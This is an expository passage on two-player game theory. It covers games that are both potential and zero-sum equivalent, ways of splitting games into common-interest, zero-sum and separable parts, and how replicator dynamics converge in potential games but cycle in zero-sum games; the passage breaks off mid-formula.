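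A matrix whose four-cell differences are all zero splits into an amount that depends only on the row and an amount that depends only on the column. The row player therefore receives *r*ᵢ + *c*ⱼ and the column player *d*ᵢ + *e*ⱼ. Payoffs of this form are additively separable. Removing the shifts *c*ⱼ and *d*ᵢ leaves the row player with *r*ᵢ and the column player with *e*ⱼ, so each player's payoff depends only on their own choice. Hwang and Rey-Bellet use *r*ᵢ and *e*ⱼ to write down both equivalent games. In the common-interest game, both players receive *r*ᵢ + *e*ⱼ. In the zero-sum game, the row player receives *r*ᵢ − *e*ⱼ and the column player the negative of that.

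Each player's choice can still raise or lower the other's payoff through the shifts, but it doesn't change the other's best choice. The row with the largest *r*ᵢ is best against every column, and the column with the largest *e*ⱼ is best against every row. If there is only one such row and one such column, both are strictly dominant.

Hwang and Rey-Bellet prove that this is true whenever a game has finitely many equilibria. If two rows tied for the largest *r*ᵢ, the row player could mix them in any proportion, and each mixture would form an equilibrium with the column player's best column, so there would be infinitely many. Such ties are exceptional among separable games, which are themselves exceptional among all games. Describing the incentives in a general 3×3 game takes twelve payoff differences, while a separable one takes only four.

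### A zero-sum game with a potential

Legacci, in *A potential zero-sum game*, gives a small example:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | −1, 1 | 2, −2 |
| Down | 3, −3 | 6, −6 |

The payoffs add up to zero in every cell, and the row player's four-cell difference is −1 − 2 − 3 + 6 = 0. The potential is 3 and 0 in the top row and 7 and 4 in the bottom row. There are four switches to check:

| Switch | Change in the player's payoff | Change in the potential |
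|---|---|---|
| Row player, Up to Down, against Left | −1 to 3, a gain of 4 | 3 to 7, a rise of 4 |
| Row player, Up to Down, against Right | 2 to 6, a gain of 4 | 0 to 4, a rise of 4 |
| Column player, Left to Right, against Up | 1 to −2, a loss of 3 | 3 to 0, a fall of 3 |
| Column player, Left to Right, against Down | −3 to −6, a loss of 3 | 7 to 4, a fall of 3 |

Each of the row player's payoffs is the sum of a row amount, 0 or 4, and a column amount, −1 or 2. The potential is the row amount minus the column amount, plus 2. The column amount has a minus sign because the column player wants the row player's payoff to be small.

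Down and Left are strictly dominant, so (Down, Left) has the highest potential and is the minimax solution, with a value of 3. Legacci points out that the overlap is not trivial, since each player can gain by switching strategies from some outcomes. A game in which nobody could gain or lose by switching would trivially belong to both classes.

Reversing the column player's payoffs leaves every four-cell difference at zero, so if a game is in the overlap, its reflection is too. In this example, the column player would then always gain 3 by choosing Right, and the equilibrium would move to (Down, Right), where both players get 6.

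### Three Prisoner's Dilemmas

In the donation game, each player can pay 1 to give the other 3.

| Donation game | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| Defect | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

Each player loses 1 by cooperating and gains 3 if the other cooperates. These payoffs are separable, so the game belongs to both classes. Its incentives match those of the Prisoner's Dilemma at the start, so the two games have the same potential and the same equivalent zero-sum game.

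Many presentations of the Prisoner's Dilemma use different payoffs:

| Unequal gains | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting now gains 2 against a cooperator but only 1 against a defector. Both players' four-cell differences are 3 − 0 − 5 + 1 = −1. Because the differences are equal, the game has a potential, which is 0 at mutual cooperation, 2 if one player defects and 3 if both do. But the differences add up to −2, so no shifts can make the game zero-sum. Rescaling can't either, because the differences have the same sign.

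Hwang and Rey-Bellet give a shorter zero-sum test for symmetric games. A symmetric game is zero-sum equivalent exactly when, for any two strategies, the sum of what they earn against each other equals the sum of what each earns against itself. The donation game passes, since −1 + 3 = 2 + 0, but the game with unequal gains fails, since 0 + 5 is more than 3 + 1. Every symmetric game with two strategies per player has a potential, so any that passes the test belongs to both classes. With three strategies per player, a game can pass the test without having a potential, as Rock-Paper-Scissors does.

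A Prisoner's Dilemma that is not symmetric can be zero-sum equivalent without having a potential. Keep the row player's payoffs from the last game and change the column player's:

| Opposite gains | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Defect | 5, 0 | 1, 2 |

The column player gains 1 by defecting against a cooperator and 2 by defecting against a defector, while the row player gains 2 and 1 respectively. The four-cell differences are −1 and 1, so they sum to zero but are not equal.

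| Game | Row player's gain from defecting, against a cooperator and a defector | Column player's gain, likewise | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donation game | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 | Zero-sum equivalent and potential |
| Unequal gains | 2 and 1 | 2 and 1 | Potential only |
| Opposite gains | 2 and 1 | 1 and 2 | Zero-sum equivalent only |

All three games have the same preference graph, and defecting is strictly dominant in each. So a game can have strictly dominant strategies without being in the overlap.

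### Separable games and relative payoffs

Brânzei, Mallozzi and Tijs (2003), in *Supermodular games and potential games*, proved that a two-player game whose payoffs add up to exactly zero has a potential if and only if its payoffs are additively separable. In a supermodular game, each player's strategies are ordered, and a player's gain from moving to a higher strategy never falls when the other player moves to a higher one. For two players, this means that no four-cell difference is negative when the rows and columns are in order. In a zero-sum game, the two players' differences are negatives of each other, so both must be zero. A zero-sum game is therefore supermodular only if it is separable.

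Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper (2011) studied symmetric zero-sum games in *Pure Strategy Equilibria in Symmetric Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*. If the row player's four-cell differences are never negative in such a game, the payoffs must be separable. This is because exchanging the players' roles turns each difference into the negative of another, so if none is negative, all must be zero. The result can fail without symmetry, as in the running example, which has a row difference of 5 and is not separable.

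A symmetric zero-sum game with two strategies has payoffs of 0 when the players match and some number *a* or −*a* when they do not, so it is always separable. With three strategies it need not be. Duersch and colleagues give the game below, which shows the row player's payoffs:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −1 | −3 |
| B | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| C | 3 | 1 | 0 |

C is strictly dominant, but its advantage over A is 3 when the opponent plays A or C and 2 when the opponent plays B. Because the advantage varies, the game has no potential. Hwang and Rey-Bellet extended the result beyond exactly zero-sum games by showing that every game with separable payoffs is equivalent to both a zero-sum game and a common-interest game.

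Separable games can also arise when players care only about doing better than their opponent. Suppose each player's new payoff is their old payoff minus their opponent's. The new game is zero-sum, and the row player's new four-cell difference is their old one minus the column player's. This difference is zero in every block, which makes the new game separable, exactly when the original game has a potential. Duersch and colleagues prove this for symmetric games, and the calculation works for any two-player game.

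Take the two firms that sell the same good at a price of 10 − *x* − *y*, and suppose that each unit costs 2 to make. The first firm's profit minus the second's is

(*x* − *y*)(8 − *x* − *y*) = (8*x* − *x*²) − (8*y* − *y*²).

The *xy* term cancels, so producing 4 is a dominant strategy for each firm. The price then falls to 2, the cost of a unit, and neither firm makes a profit. If the firms instead maximised their own profits, each would produce 8/3, the price would be 14/3 and each would earn 64/9, or about 7.1.

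### When only the preferences overlap

A game can have the same preference graph as a zero-sum game and as a potential game without being equivalent to either. Biggar and Shames proved that if such a game has no ties, it is dominance-solvable.

This is a weaker conclusion than in the separable case, because a player may have no dominant strategy at the start. Consider this game:

| | Left | Right |
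|---|---|---|
| Top | 2, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Middle | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |

The column player prefers Left unless the row player picks Bottom, and the row player's best choice depends on the column. Top and Middle both dominate Bottom. Once Bottom is eliminated, Left dominates Right, and once Right is eliminated, Top dominates Middle, which leaves only (Top, Left).

The two games below have the same preference graph as this one. In the common-interest game, both players receive the number shown, and in the zero-sum game, the column player pays it to the row player.

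| | Common-interest, Left | Common-interest, Right | Zero-sum, Left | Zero-sum, Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 5 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Middle | 4 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Bottom | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The same three rounds of removal solve both games. Neither game is separable, because the row player's four-cell difference in the block formed by Top and Middle is 2 in both games.

Biggar and Shames derive their result from a theorem about all two-player games. If a game is not dominance-solvable, every strategy that survives the removal of dominated strategies belongs to a 2×2 block with the graph of Matching Pennies or Coordination. Zero-sum games have no Coordination blocks, and potential games have no Matching Pennies blocks. A game with the same graph as both a zero-sum game and a potential game therefore has neither kind of block, so it must be dominance-solvable.

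To prove the theorem for games without ties, remove dominated strategies until none is left, and suppose more than one strategy pair remains. Each player must then have at least two strategies, because if one player had only one strategy, the other player's best reply would dominate their other strategies. Take any remaining column *h* and suppose it belongs to no Matching Pennies or Coordination block.

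1. Let *s* be the row player's worst row against *h*, and *t* the best. Since *t* does not dominate *s*, there is a column *k* against which the row player prefers *s* to *t*.
2. If the column player preferred *h* in one of these rows and *k* in the other, the four cells would form a Matching Pennies or Coordination block. The column player must therefore prefer the same column in both rows. Suppose it is *h*.
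3. Take any other row *u*. Against *k*, the row player ranks *u* either below *s* or above *t*, because *s* ranks above *t*. If *u* is below *s*, the column player must prefer *h* in row *u*, or else rows *s* and *u* would form a Matching Pennies block with columns *h* and *k*. If *u* is above *t*, the column player must again prefer *h*, or else rows *t* and *u* would form a Coordination block with these columns.
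4. The column player therefore prefers *h* to *k* in every row, so *h* dominates *k*. This is a contradiction, because no dominated strategies remain. If the column player preferred *k* in step 2, the same argument, with Matching Pennies and Coordination exchanged, shows that *k* dominates *h*.

The proof for a row is the same with the players exchanged. So a game without ties is dominance-solvable if every 2×2 block has a dominated strategy. Shapley proved in 1964 that a finite zero-sum game has a pure equilibrium if every 2×2 block has one, a related result that Duersch and colleagues cite. The converse of Biggar and Shames's result is false, since a coordination game with a dominant third strategy added for each player is dominance-solvable but does not have the graph of any zero-sum game.

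A game with ties can belong to both classes without being dominance-solvable. The simplest example is a game in which every payoff is 0. Biggar and Shames's theorem also covers ties, if one counts blocks that could become Matching Pennies or Coordination once the ties are broken. In a game that shares its graph with both a zero-sum and a potential game, such a block can contain only ties. Therefore, if the game is not dominance-solvable, every surviving strategy belongs to a block in which neither player has a reason to switch.

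The result for preferences covers more games than the result for separable payoffs. Strategically equivalent games have the same preference graph, because shifts do not change which of two strategies a player prefers. The converse is false, as the three Prisoner's Dilemmas show. Biggar and Shames state this correctly when they define the terms, but reverse the implication in a later sentence comparing their theorem with Hwang and Rey-Bellet's. *Preference graphs* also gives the correct direction, because strategic equivalence requires players to rank their mixed strategies the same way in both games, while having the same graph requires this only for pure strategies.

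## Can every game be split into zero-sum and potential parts?

Every two-player game is the sum of a zero-sum game and a potential game, where adding two games means adding their payoffs cell by cell. This holds even though a game with randomly chosen payoffs almost never belongs to either class. Many such pairs add up to the same game, so the difficulty is choosing parts that reflect the players' incentives.

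### Splitting the payoffs

Let *A* hold the row player's payoffs and *B* the column player's. Then

*A* = (*A* + *B*)/2 + (*A* − *B*)/2 and *B* = (*A* + *B*)/2 − (*A* − *B*)/2.

Any two-player game is the sum of a common-interest game and a zero-sum game. If the row player's payoff is *A* and the column player's is *B*, both players receive the average, *C* = (*A* + *B*)/2, in the common-interest game, and the column player pays the row player *Z* = (*A* − *B*)/2 in the zero-sum game. This split is unique because the equations *A* = *C* + *Z* and *B* = *C* − *Z* have only one solution. *Flows and Decompositions of Games* (Candogan, Menache and colleagues, 2010) cites a 1974 paper by Başar and Ho for the idea.

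Adam and Ehud Kalai used this split to propose how two players who can sign contracts and pay each other should divide the proceeds. *Cooperative Equilibrium* (2014) reviews their solution, the coco value, short for cooperative-competitive. Each player gets the largest entry of the common-interest game, and the column player then pays the row player the value of the zero-sum game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the common-interest game has rows (2, 3/2) and (3/2, 1), and the zero-sum game has rows (0, −3/2) and (3/2, 0). The zero-sum game has value 0, so the coco value is 2 each, the payoff from mutual cooperation. In the shifted version, where mutual defection gives each player 1 and mutual cooperation gives each −1, the coco value is 1 each. Shifts should matter here because players who can sign contracts care about the total payoff, not just what they gain by switching.

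This sensitivity to shifts is a defect for studying equilibria. Candogan and colleagues use a game in which each player receives 1 for choosing their first strategy and −1 for choosing their second, whatever the other does. Apart from shifts and a doubling of the payoffs, this is the Prisoner's Dilemma with defecting listed first. Each player's payoff depends only on their own choice, so adding it to or subtracting it from the other player's payoff is a shift.

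| Version of the game | Common-interest part | Zero-sum part, row player's payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| As given | rows (1, 0) and (0, −1) | rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0) |
| Each player's payoff plus the other's | rows (2, 0) and (0, −2) | 0 everywhere |
| Each player's payoff minus the other's | 0 everywhere | rows (0, 2) and (−2, 0) |

All three versions have the same incentives, yet the game comes out as an even mixture, as purely common-interest or as purely zero-sum.

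### Removing the shifts

Normalising a game fixes the shifts by subtracting, for each choice of the opponent, the average of a player's payoffs over that player's own strategies. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the row player receives 2 for cooperating and 3 for defecting against a cooperator, and 0 and 1 against a defector. Subtracting the averages, 5/2 and 1/2, leaves −½ for cooperating and ½ for defecting in both columns. In a normalised game, a player who mixes evenly over their strategies has an expected payoff of 0 whatever the opponent does.

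Every game is strategically equivalent to exactly one normalised game. Two equivalent normalised games can differ only by a shift in each player's payoffs. That shift must add up to zero over the player's own strategies, and it is the same for each of them, so it must be zero.

The other tool is geometry. A 3×3 game has 18 payoffs, so it is a point in 18-dimensional space, and its squared length is the sum of its squared payoffs. Two games are orthogonal, or at right angles, if multiplying each payoff in one by the matching payoff in the other and adding the products gives zero. To find the potential game nearest to a given game, one drops a perpendicular from the game onto the set of potential games, as one would from a point onto a plane. The perpendicular is what remains of the game after subtracting that nearest potential game, and it is orthogonal to every potential game.

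Common-interest games are orthogonal to zero-sum games. If the first has payoff *C* for both players and the second has payoffs *Z* and −*Z*, each cell contributes *CZ* and −*CZ* to the inner product, which cancel. Shifts are orthogonal to normalised games because the inner product multiplies payoffs that add up to zero by one common number.

### Unique splits

Hwang and Rey-Bellet build their splits on these two facts. A game orthogonal to every potential game is orthogonal to every common-interest game, so its payoffs sum to zero in each cell, and to every shift, so it is normalised. The games orthogonal to all potential games are therefore the normalised zero-sum games, and every game can be written in exactly one way as the sum of a potential game and a normalised zero-sum game.

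The same argument with the roles exchanged shows that every game is, in exactly one way, the sum of a zero-sum equivalent game and a normalised common-interest game. Together the two results give a split into three parts:

- a normalised common-interest game;
- a normalised zero-sum game;
- a game that belongs to both classes, and so has additively separable payoffs and, apart from ties, dominant strategies.

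*Simple Characterizations of Potential Games and Zero-sum Equivalent Games* (Hwang and Rey-Bellet, 2020) tests for the two classes using averages of the payoffs. The same averages can be used to remove from *A* and *B* every amount that depends on only one player's choice, which leaves *Ã* and *B̃*. The simple split then gives a common-interest part, (*Ã* + *B̃*)/2, and a zero-sum part, (*Ã* − *B̃*)/2. The removed amounts, *A* − *Ã* and *B* − *B̃*, form the separable part.

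The four-cell tests are also orthogonality conditions. Placing Matching Pennies on two rows and two columns of a larger table, with 0 everywhere else, gives a normalised zero-sum game. Multiplying its payoffs by the corresponding payoffs of another game and adding the products gives the row player's four-cell difference minus the column player's. Monderer and Shapley's test therefore checks that a game is orthogonal to every Matching Pennies placed this way. Using a common-interest game with payoffs 1 and −1 instead gives the sum of the two differences, which the zero-sum test requires to be 0.

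Reflection, which replaces *B* by −*B*, swaps the normalised parts (*Ã* + *B̃*)/2 and (*Ã* − *B̃*)/2 and keeps the separable part separable. Any game's common-interest matrix is therefore the zero-sum matrix of its reflection, which extends the reflection theorem to games that belong to neither class.

If each player has *n* strategies, a game has 2*n*² payoffs, so the space of such games has 2*n*² dimensions. Shifts account for 2*n* of these, separable incentives for 2(*n* − 1), and the two normalised parts for (*n* − 1)² each. A 3×3 game divides into parts with 6, 4, 4 and 4 dimensions, and a 10×10 game into parts with 20, 18, 81 and 81.

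### A worked example

Hwang and Rey-Bellet illustrate the split with a symmetric game:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4, 4 | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |
| 2 | 1, −1 | 2, 2 | −2, 0 |
| 3 | −1, 1 | 0, −2 | 2, 2 |

The row player's payoffs average 4/3, 1/3 and 1/3 across the rows, the same down the columns, and 2/3 overall. The top left entry of *Ã* is 4 − 4/3 − 4/3 + 2/3 = 2. Treating every entry this way gives

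*Ã* with rows (2, −2, 0), (0, 2, −2) and (−2, 0, 2).

Because the game is symmetric, *B̃* is the transpose of *Ã*, with rows (2, 0, −2), (−2, 2, 0) and (0, −2, 2). The matrix (*Ã* + *B̃*)/2 has 2 on the diagonal and −1 elsewhere. The matrix (*Ã* − *B̃*)/2 has rows (0, −1, 1), (1, 0, −1) and (−1, 1, 0), which is Rock-Paper-Scissors. The remainder *A* − *Ã* has rows (2, 1, 1), (1, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 0). It adds 1 when the player chooses the first strategy and 1 when the opponent does. The amount that depends on the opponent's choice is a shift.

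The table lists the row player's payoffs against the opponent's strategies 1, 2 and 3:

| Own strategy | Common-interest | Zero-sum | Separable | Shift | Whole game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, −1, −1 | 0, −1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 4, −1, 1 |
| 2 | −1, 2, −1 | 1, 0, −1 | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 2, −2 |
| 3 | −1, −1, 2 | −1, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | −1, 0, 2 |

The separable part and the shift are unique only as a sum. Normalising the separable part makes each of them unique, and the separable part then gives a payoff of 2/3 for the first strategy and −1/3 for the others. The parts can then be compared by size. Each player's payoffs in the normalised game have a squared length of 26, of which the common-interest part contributes 18, the zero-sum part 6 and the separable part 2.

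### Equilibria of the parts and of the whole

In a symmetric equilibrium, both players use the same mixed strategy. These are the symmetric equilibria of each part, written as the probabilities of strategies 1, 2 and 3:

| Game | Symmetric equilibria |
|---|---|
| Common-interest part | (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1), (½, ½, 0), (½, 0, ½), (0, ½, ½), (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) |
| Zero-sum part | (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) |
| Separable part | (1, 0, 0) |
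| Shift | every mixed strategy |
| Whole game | (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1), (½, ½, 0), (1/6, 0, 5/6), (0, 2/3, 1/3), (1/6, 1/2, 1/3) |

The whole game resembles its largest part, the common-interest part. Both have one symmetric equilibrium for each set of strategies that players might mix, which makes seven each, but only four of the seven are the same in both games. One of these four is (½, ½, 0). Against any mixture of strategies 1 and 2, the zero-sum part makes strategy 2 better than strategy 1 by 1, and the separable part makes strategy 1 better by 1, so they cancel.

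Hwang and Rey-Bellet prove that an equilibrium shared by two games is also an equilibrium of their sum. For example, (½, ½, 0) is an equilibrium of the common-interest part and of the sum of the other parts. But a sum can have equilibria that its parts do not share. The example also splits into Rock-Paper-Scissors and a potential game with rows (4, 0, 0), (0, 2, −1) and (0, −1, 2). The only equilibrium of Rock-Paper-Scissors is (⅓, ⅓, ⅓), which is not an equilibrium of the potential game. The two parts therefore have no equilibrium in common, but their sum has at least seven.

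The relative size of the parts also affects which pure equilibria exist. If the Rock-Paper-Scissors part is multiplied by *t* and the rest is unchanged, the pure equilibrium at strategy 3 disappears when *t* passes 2, the one at strategy 2 when *t* passes 3, and the one at strategy 1 when *t* passes 4. For larger *t*, the game has no pure equilibrium.

Even when a game has only one equilibrium, that equilibrium need not lie between those of its parts. The running example splits into Matching Pennies with stakes of 5/4 and a separable game in which Top earns the row player ½ more than Bottom and Right earns the column player ½ more than Left. In equilibrium, the row player plays Top half the time in the first part and always in the second, but only 2/5 of the time in the whole game. This is because the row player's mixture has to leave the column player indifferent between Left and Right.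 The separable part makes Right more attractive to the column player, and Right does best against Top, so the row player must play Top less often to compensate.

### Potential, harmonic and non-strategic parts

Candogan and colleagues start from the preference graph, with each arrow labelled by the size of the gain. They treat the labels as a flow and split it with a version of Helmholtz's theorem, which physicists use to separate a flow that runs downhill from one that circulates. The potential part comes from the function on strategy pairs whose differences best match the gains by least squares. The harmonic part is the rest of the gains, and the non-strategic part contains the shifts.

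A game is harmonic if, at every strategy pair, the gains and losses from every switch a single player could make add up to zero. In every cell of Matching Pennies, one player would gain 2 by switching and the other would lose 2. Harmonic games seldom have pure equilibria. No switch brings a gain at a pure equilibrium, so the changes can add up to zero only if each one is zero, which means both players are indifferent among all their strategies there.

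This split agrees with Hwang and Rey-Bellet's only when both players have the same number of strategies. Suppose a normalised game has *m* rows and *n* columns. Since the row player's payoffs in each column add up to zero, the row player's gains from all switches out of a cell add up to −*m* times the payoff there. The column player's add up to −*n* times theirs. The game is harmonic when

*mA* + *nB* = 0,

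which makes it zero-sum if *m* = *n* and only a rescaled zero-sum game otherwise. With two rows and three columns, the row player's stakes must be 3 for every 2 of the column player's.

Suppose a zero-sum game pays the row player 1, −1, 0 in the first row and −1, 1, 0 in the second. The game is normalised, so in Hwang and Rey-Bellet's split it has only a zero-sum part. In Candogan and colleagues' split, the harmonic part pays the row player 6/5 of the original matrix and the column player −4/5 of it. The potential part is a common-interest game that pays both players −1/5 of the matrix.

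Mixing evenly is an equilibrium of every harmonic game, but it is not the only one when the players have unequal numbers of strategies. In a normalised 2×3 game, the second row is the negative of the first. The column player therefore makes the row player indifferent with any mixture that gives one row an average payoff of zero, and a line of mixtures over the three columns does this. Candogan and colleagues prove that in almost all two-player harmonic games the player with fewer strategies mixes evenly in every equilibrium.

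The non-strategic part has no effect on equilibria but can change how good they are for the players. For any game with a pure equilibrium, Candogan and colleagues shift the payoffs so that the pure equilibria are exactly the Pareto optimal cells, meaning those where no other cell is better for one player without being worse for another. They make every player's payoff 0 at every pure equilibrium, and subtract a large amount from a player's payoffs wherever the other players' choices are not part of any pure equilibrium. No payoff is then positive, and in every cell that is not a pure equilibrium at least one player gets less than 0.

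They also use the split to find approximate equilibria. If *α* is the distance from a game to its nearest potential game, with each player's squared payoffs weighted by that player's number of strategies, then every equilibrium of the potential game is an *ε*-equilibrium of the original with

*ε* ≤ 2*α*/√*h*,

where *h* is the smaller number of strategies. The bound can be loose. In the 3×3 example, the distance is 6 and the bound is about 6.9, while no single switch in the game gains more than 5. Comparing the tables directly works better. The payoffs in the two games differ by at most 1, so no player at an equilibrium of the potential part can gain more than 2 in the whole game. At its seven symmetric equilibria the largest gain is in fact 2/3. Candogan and colleagues suggest that a distance based on the largest difference in gains would give better bounds, but it has no such simple formula.

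### A geometric version

In *A Geometric Decomposition of Finite Games*, Legacci, Mertikopoulos and Pradelski (2024) work with mixed strategies instead of the graph. At each pair of mixed strategies, they draw an arrow showing the direction in which the replicator dynamics move the pair. Under these dynamics, a strategy becomes more likely when it earns more than the player's average payoff and less likely when it earns less. In ordinary space, Helmholtz's theorem splits a field of arrows into a part that points in the direction in which some function increases fastest and an incompressible part, which moves points without crowding them together or spreading them out.

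Under ordinary distance, the arrows of a game with a potential may not follow the slope of any function. This happens even when the game is just a single player choosing between payoffs of 0 and 1. The arrows do follow a slope under the Shahshahani metric, which gives a change in a strategy's probability more weight when the strategy is rare. With this metric, Legacci and colleagues prove that a game is harmonic exactly when its arrows form an incompressible flow, so their split agrees with the earlier one up to shifts. The result also explains why the learners they study circle in harmonic games instead of settling down.

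### Duplicated strategies and weights

All the normalised splits rely on averages over a player's strategies, so they depend on how one lists those strategies. Abdou, Pnevmatikos and colleagues (2019), in *Decomposition of games*, duplicate Tails for the row player in Matching Pennies:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| Tails | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |
| Tails again | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

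Duplicating the tails row in Matching Pennies changes nothing of substance, since in equilibrium the row player still shows heads half the time. But Matching Pennies is purely harmonic, while the new game has a potential part, with potential 3/5 and −3/5 in the first row and 1/5 and −1/5 in the other two. Hwang and Rey-Bellet's split still has no common-interest part, but it acquires a separable part in which the column player gains 2/3 by showing heads rather than tails. Kalai and Kalai showed that duplication does not affect the simple split into averages and half differences, though shifts do affect it.

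With continuous strategies, the range of choices has the same effect. Take the two firms with a price of 10 − *x* − *y* and a unit cost of 2. If each can produce between 0 and 4, the first firm's separable payoff is 6*x* − *x*², apart from a constant, and its dominant quantity is 3. If each can produce up to 5, the separable payoff becomes 5.5*x* − *x*² and the dominant quantity 2.75. In both cases each firm produces 8/3 in equilibrium, so neither uses the extra capacity.

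The split also changes when payoffs are rescaled. Doubling the row player's payoffs in Matching Pennies leaves the equilibrium the same, but the game now splits into a harmonic part with stakes of 3/2 and a common-interest part with stakes of ½.

Abdou and colleagues respond with a family of splits that replace the plain averages with weighted ones, using positive weights on each player's strategies. A second set of weights, on the opponents' choices, handles rescaling. If the two copies of Tails share its original weight, duplicating Tails before or after the split gives the same parts. The weights on a player's own strategies do not affect which games count as potential games, so a potential game has no harmonic part whatever those weights are. They affect only the sizes of the parts of other games.

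Legacci, Mertikopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *No-regret learning in harmonic games*, include the weights on own strategies in the definition, so a game is harmonic if some positive weights make the weighted gains from all switches add up to zero at every strategy pair. They note that every two-player zero-sum game with a completely mixed equilibrium is harmonic in this sense. The equilibrium probabilities serve as the weights. At a strategy pair where the payment is *a*, the row player's weighted average gain from staying instead of switching is *a* − *v*, where *v* is the value of the game. The column player's is *v* − *a*, so the two cancel. The running example, which plain averages divide into Matching Pennies and a separable game, is purely harmonic with weights of 2/5 and 3/5.

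Conversely, if the weighted gains cancel everywhere, then a positive multiple of *A* plus a positive multiple of *B* is the sum of an amount that depends only on the row and an amount that depends only on the column, so the game is a rescaled zero-sum game. Averaging with the weights shows that each player is indifferent when the other mixes in proportion to them. Two-player harmonic games, in the weighted sense, are therefore exactly the rescaled zero-sum games with a completely mixed equilibrium. This excludes zero-sum games with a pure equilibrium from which some switch would lower a player's payoff, including the separable ones that also have a potential.

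*Pointwise Convergence in Games with Conflicting Interest* (2025) uses the same definition to derive an identity that holds for any number of players. If each player's gain from switching to the mixture given by the weights is multiplied by that player's total weight, the results add up to zero, whatever mixed strategies the players use. A player's best reply earns at least as much as that mixture, so the gains from best replies, weighted the same way, add up to at least zero.

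For a two-player game with a single completely mixed equilibrium, the weights that make the game purely harmonic are the equilibrium probabilities, up to a scaling factor for each player, so finding the weights requires solving the game first.

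## How do learning dynamics differ between the two classes?

If players keep shifting towards strategies that earn more, they settle at an equilibrium in a potential game, but in a zero-sum game whose equilibrium mixes all strategies, they circle around it. The adjustment rule is the same in both cases, so the difference comes from the payoffs.

### The replicator dynamics

Under the replicator dynamics, the probability of a strategy grows at a rate equal to what it earns minus the player's average payoff:

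d*p*ᵢ/d*t* = *p*ᵢ((*Aq*)ᵢ − *p*ᵀ*Aq*) and d*q*ⱼ/d*t* = *q*ⱼ((*p*ᵀ*B*)ⱼ − *p*ᵀ*Bq*).

(*Aq*)ᵢ is the average payoff of row *i* against *q*. The equations come from biology, where *p* and *q* describe the make-up of two populations, but they can equally describe a learner's strategy or an agent's beliefs (Ruiz-Serra, Ay and Harré, 2026, *Bayesian Replicator Dynamics and the Inversion of Strict Dominance in Bimatrix Games*). A shift adds the same amount to the payoff of each of a player's strategies and to the player's average payoff, so it cancels. We can therefore study common-interest games in place of potential games, and zero-sum games in place of zero-sum equivalent ones.

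The replicator dynamics also describe a standard learning rule called exponential weights. Each player keeps a score for every strategy, equal to the total payoff it would have earned so far, and plays each strategy with probability proportional to *e* raised to its score. The logarithm of *p*ᵢ is then the score of row *i* minus a term that is the same for all rows. The score grows at the rate (*Aq*)ᵢ, and the common term grows at the rate of the average payoff because the probabilities must add up to 1. The logarithm of *p*ᵢ therefore grows at the rate (*Aq*)ᵢ minus the average payoff, which is the replicator equation. When play happens in separate rounds instead of continuous time, computer scientists call the rule multiplicative weights.

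### Climbing the potential

In a common-interest game, let *P* be the expected payoff that both players receive. The row player's adjustments change *P* at the rate

Σ *p*ᵢ((*Aq*)ᵢ − *p*ᵀ*Aq*)²,

which is the variance of the payoffs of the row player's strategies. The column player's adjustments add the corresponding variance. *P* therefore never falls, and it stands still only where all the strategies in use earn the same.

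In the running example, Top earns 5(*q*₁ − 2/5) more than Bottom, where *p*₁ and *q*₁ are the probabilities of Top and Left. After we reverse the column player's payoffs, Left likewise earns 5(*p*₁ − 2/5) more than Right, so

d*p*₁/d*t* = 5*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)(*q*₁ − 2/5) and d*q*₁/d*t* = 5*q*₁(1 − *q*₁)(*p*₁ − 2/5).

The shared payoff rises at the rate

25[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)(*q*₁ − 2/5)² + *q*₁(1 − *q*₁)(*p*₁ − 2/5)²].

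If both probabilities start above 2/5, play goes to (Top, Left), and if both start below, it goes to (Bottom, Right). When one is above and the other below, the players pull in opposite directions, and a second function determines where they end up:

*K*(*r*) = −(2/5) log *r* − (3/5) log(1 − *r*).

*K* is smallest at *r* = 2/5. Both *K*(*p*₁) and *K*(*q*₁) change at the rate 5(*p*₁ − 2/5)(*q*₁ − 2/5), so their difference is constant, and a path can reach the mixed equilibrium only if this difference is zero. If the row player starts with Top at 0.6, the column player must start with Left at about 0.22, the probability below 2/5 that gives the same *K*. If Left starts higher, play ends at (Top, Left). If it starts lower, play ends at (Bottom, Right), which is worse for both players.

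According to Legacci and colleagues, every path of the replicator dynamics in a potential game converges to a Nash equilibrium. Exponential weights also converge when the game is played in discrete rounds, even if players observe only the payoffs they receive.

### Circling the minimax solution

In the original zero-sum game, the column player's equation has the opposite sign:

d*q*₁/d*t* = −5*q*₁(1 − *q*₁)(*p*₁ − 2/5).

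*K*(*q*₁) now falls exactly as fast as *K*(*p*₁) rises, so their sum is constant instead of their difference. The sum is smallest at the minimax solution, and each larger value corresponds to a closed curve around it. If both players start by playing their two strategies with equal probability, each player's probability of playing the first strategy oscillates between about 0.27 and 0.54 forever.

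The same happens in any zero-sum game with a fully mixed equilibrium (*p*\*, *q*\*). The distance that stays constant is

*D* = Σ *p*\*ᵢ log(*p*\*ᵢ/*p*ᵢ) + Σ *q*\*ⱼ log(*q*\*ⱼ/*q*ⱼ),

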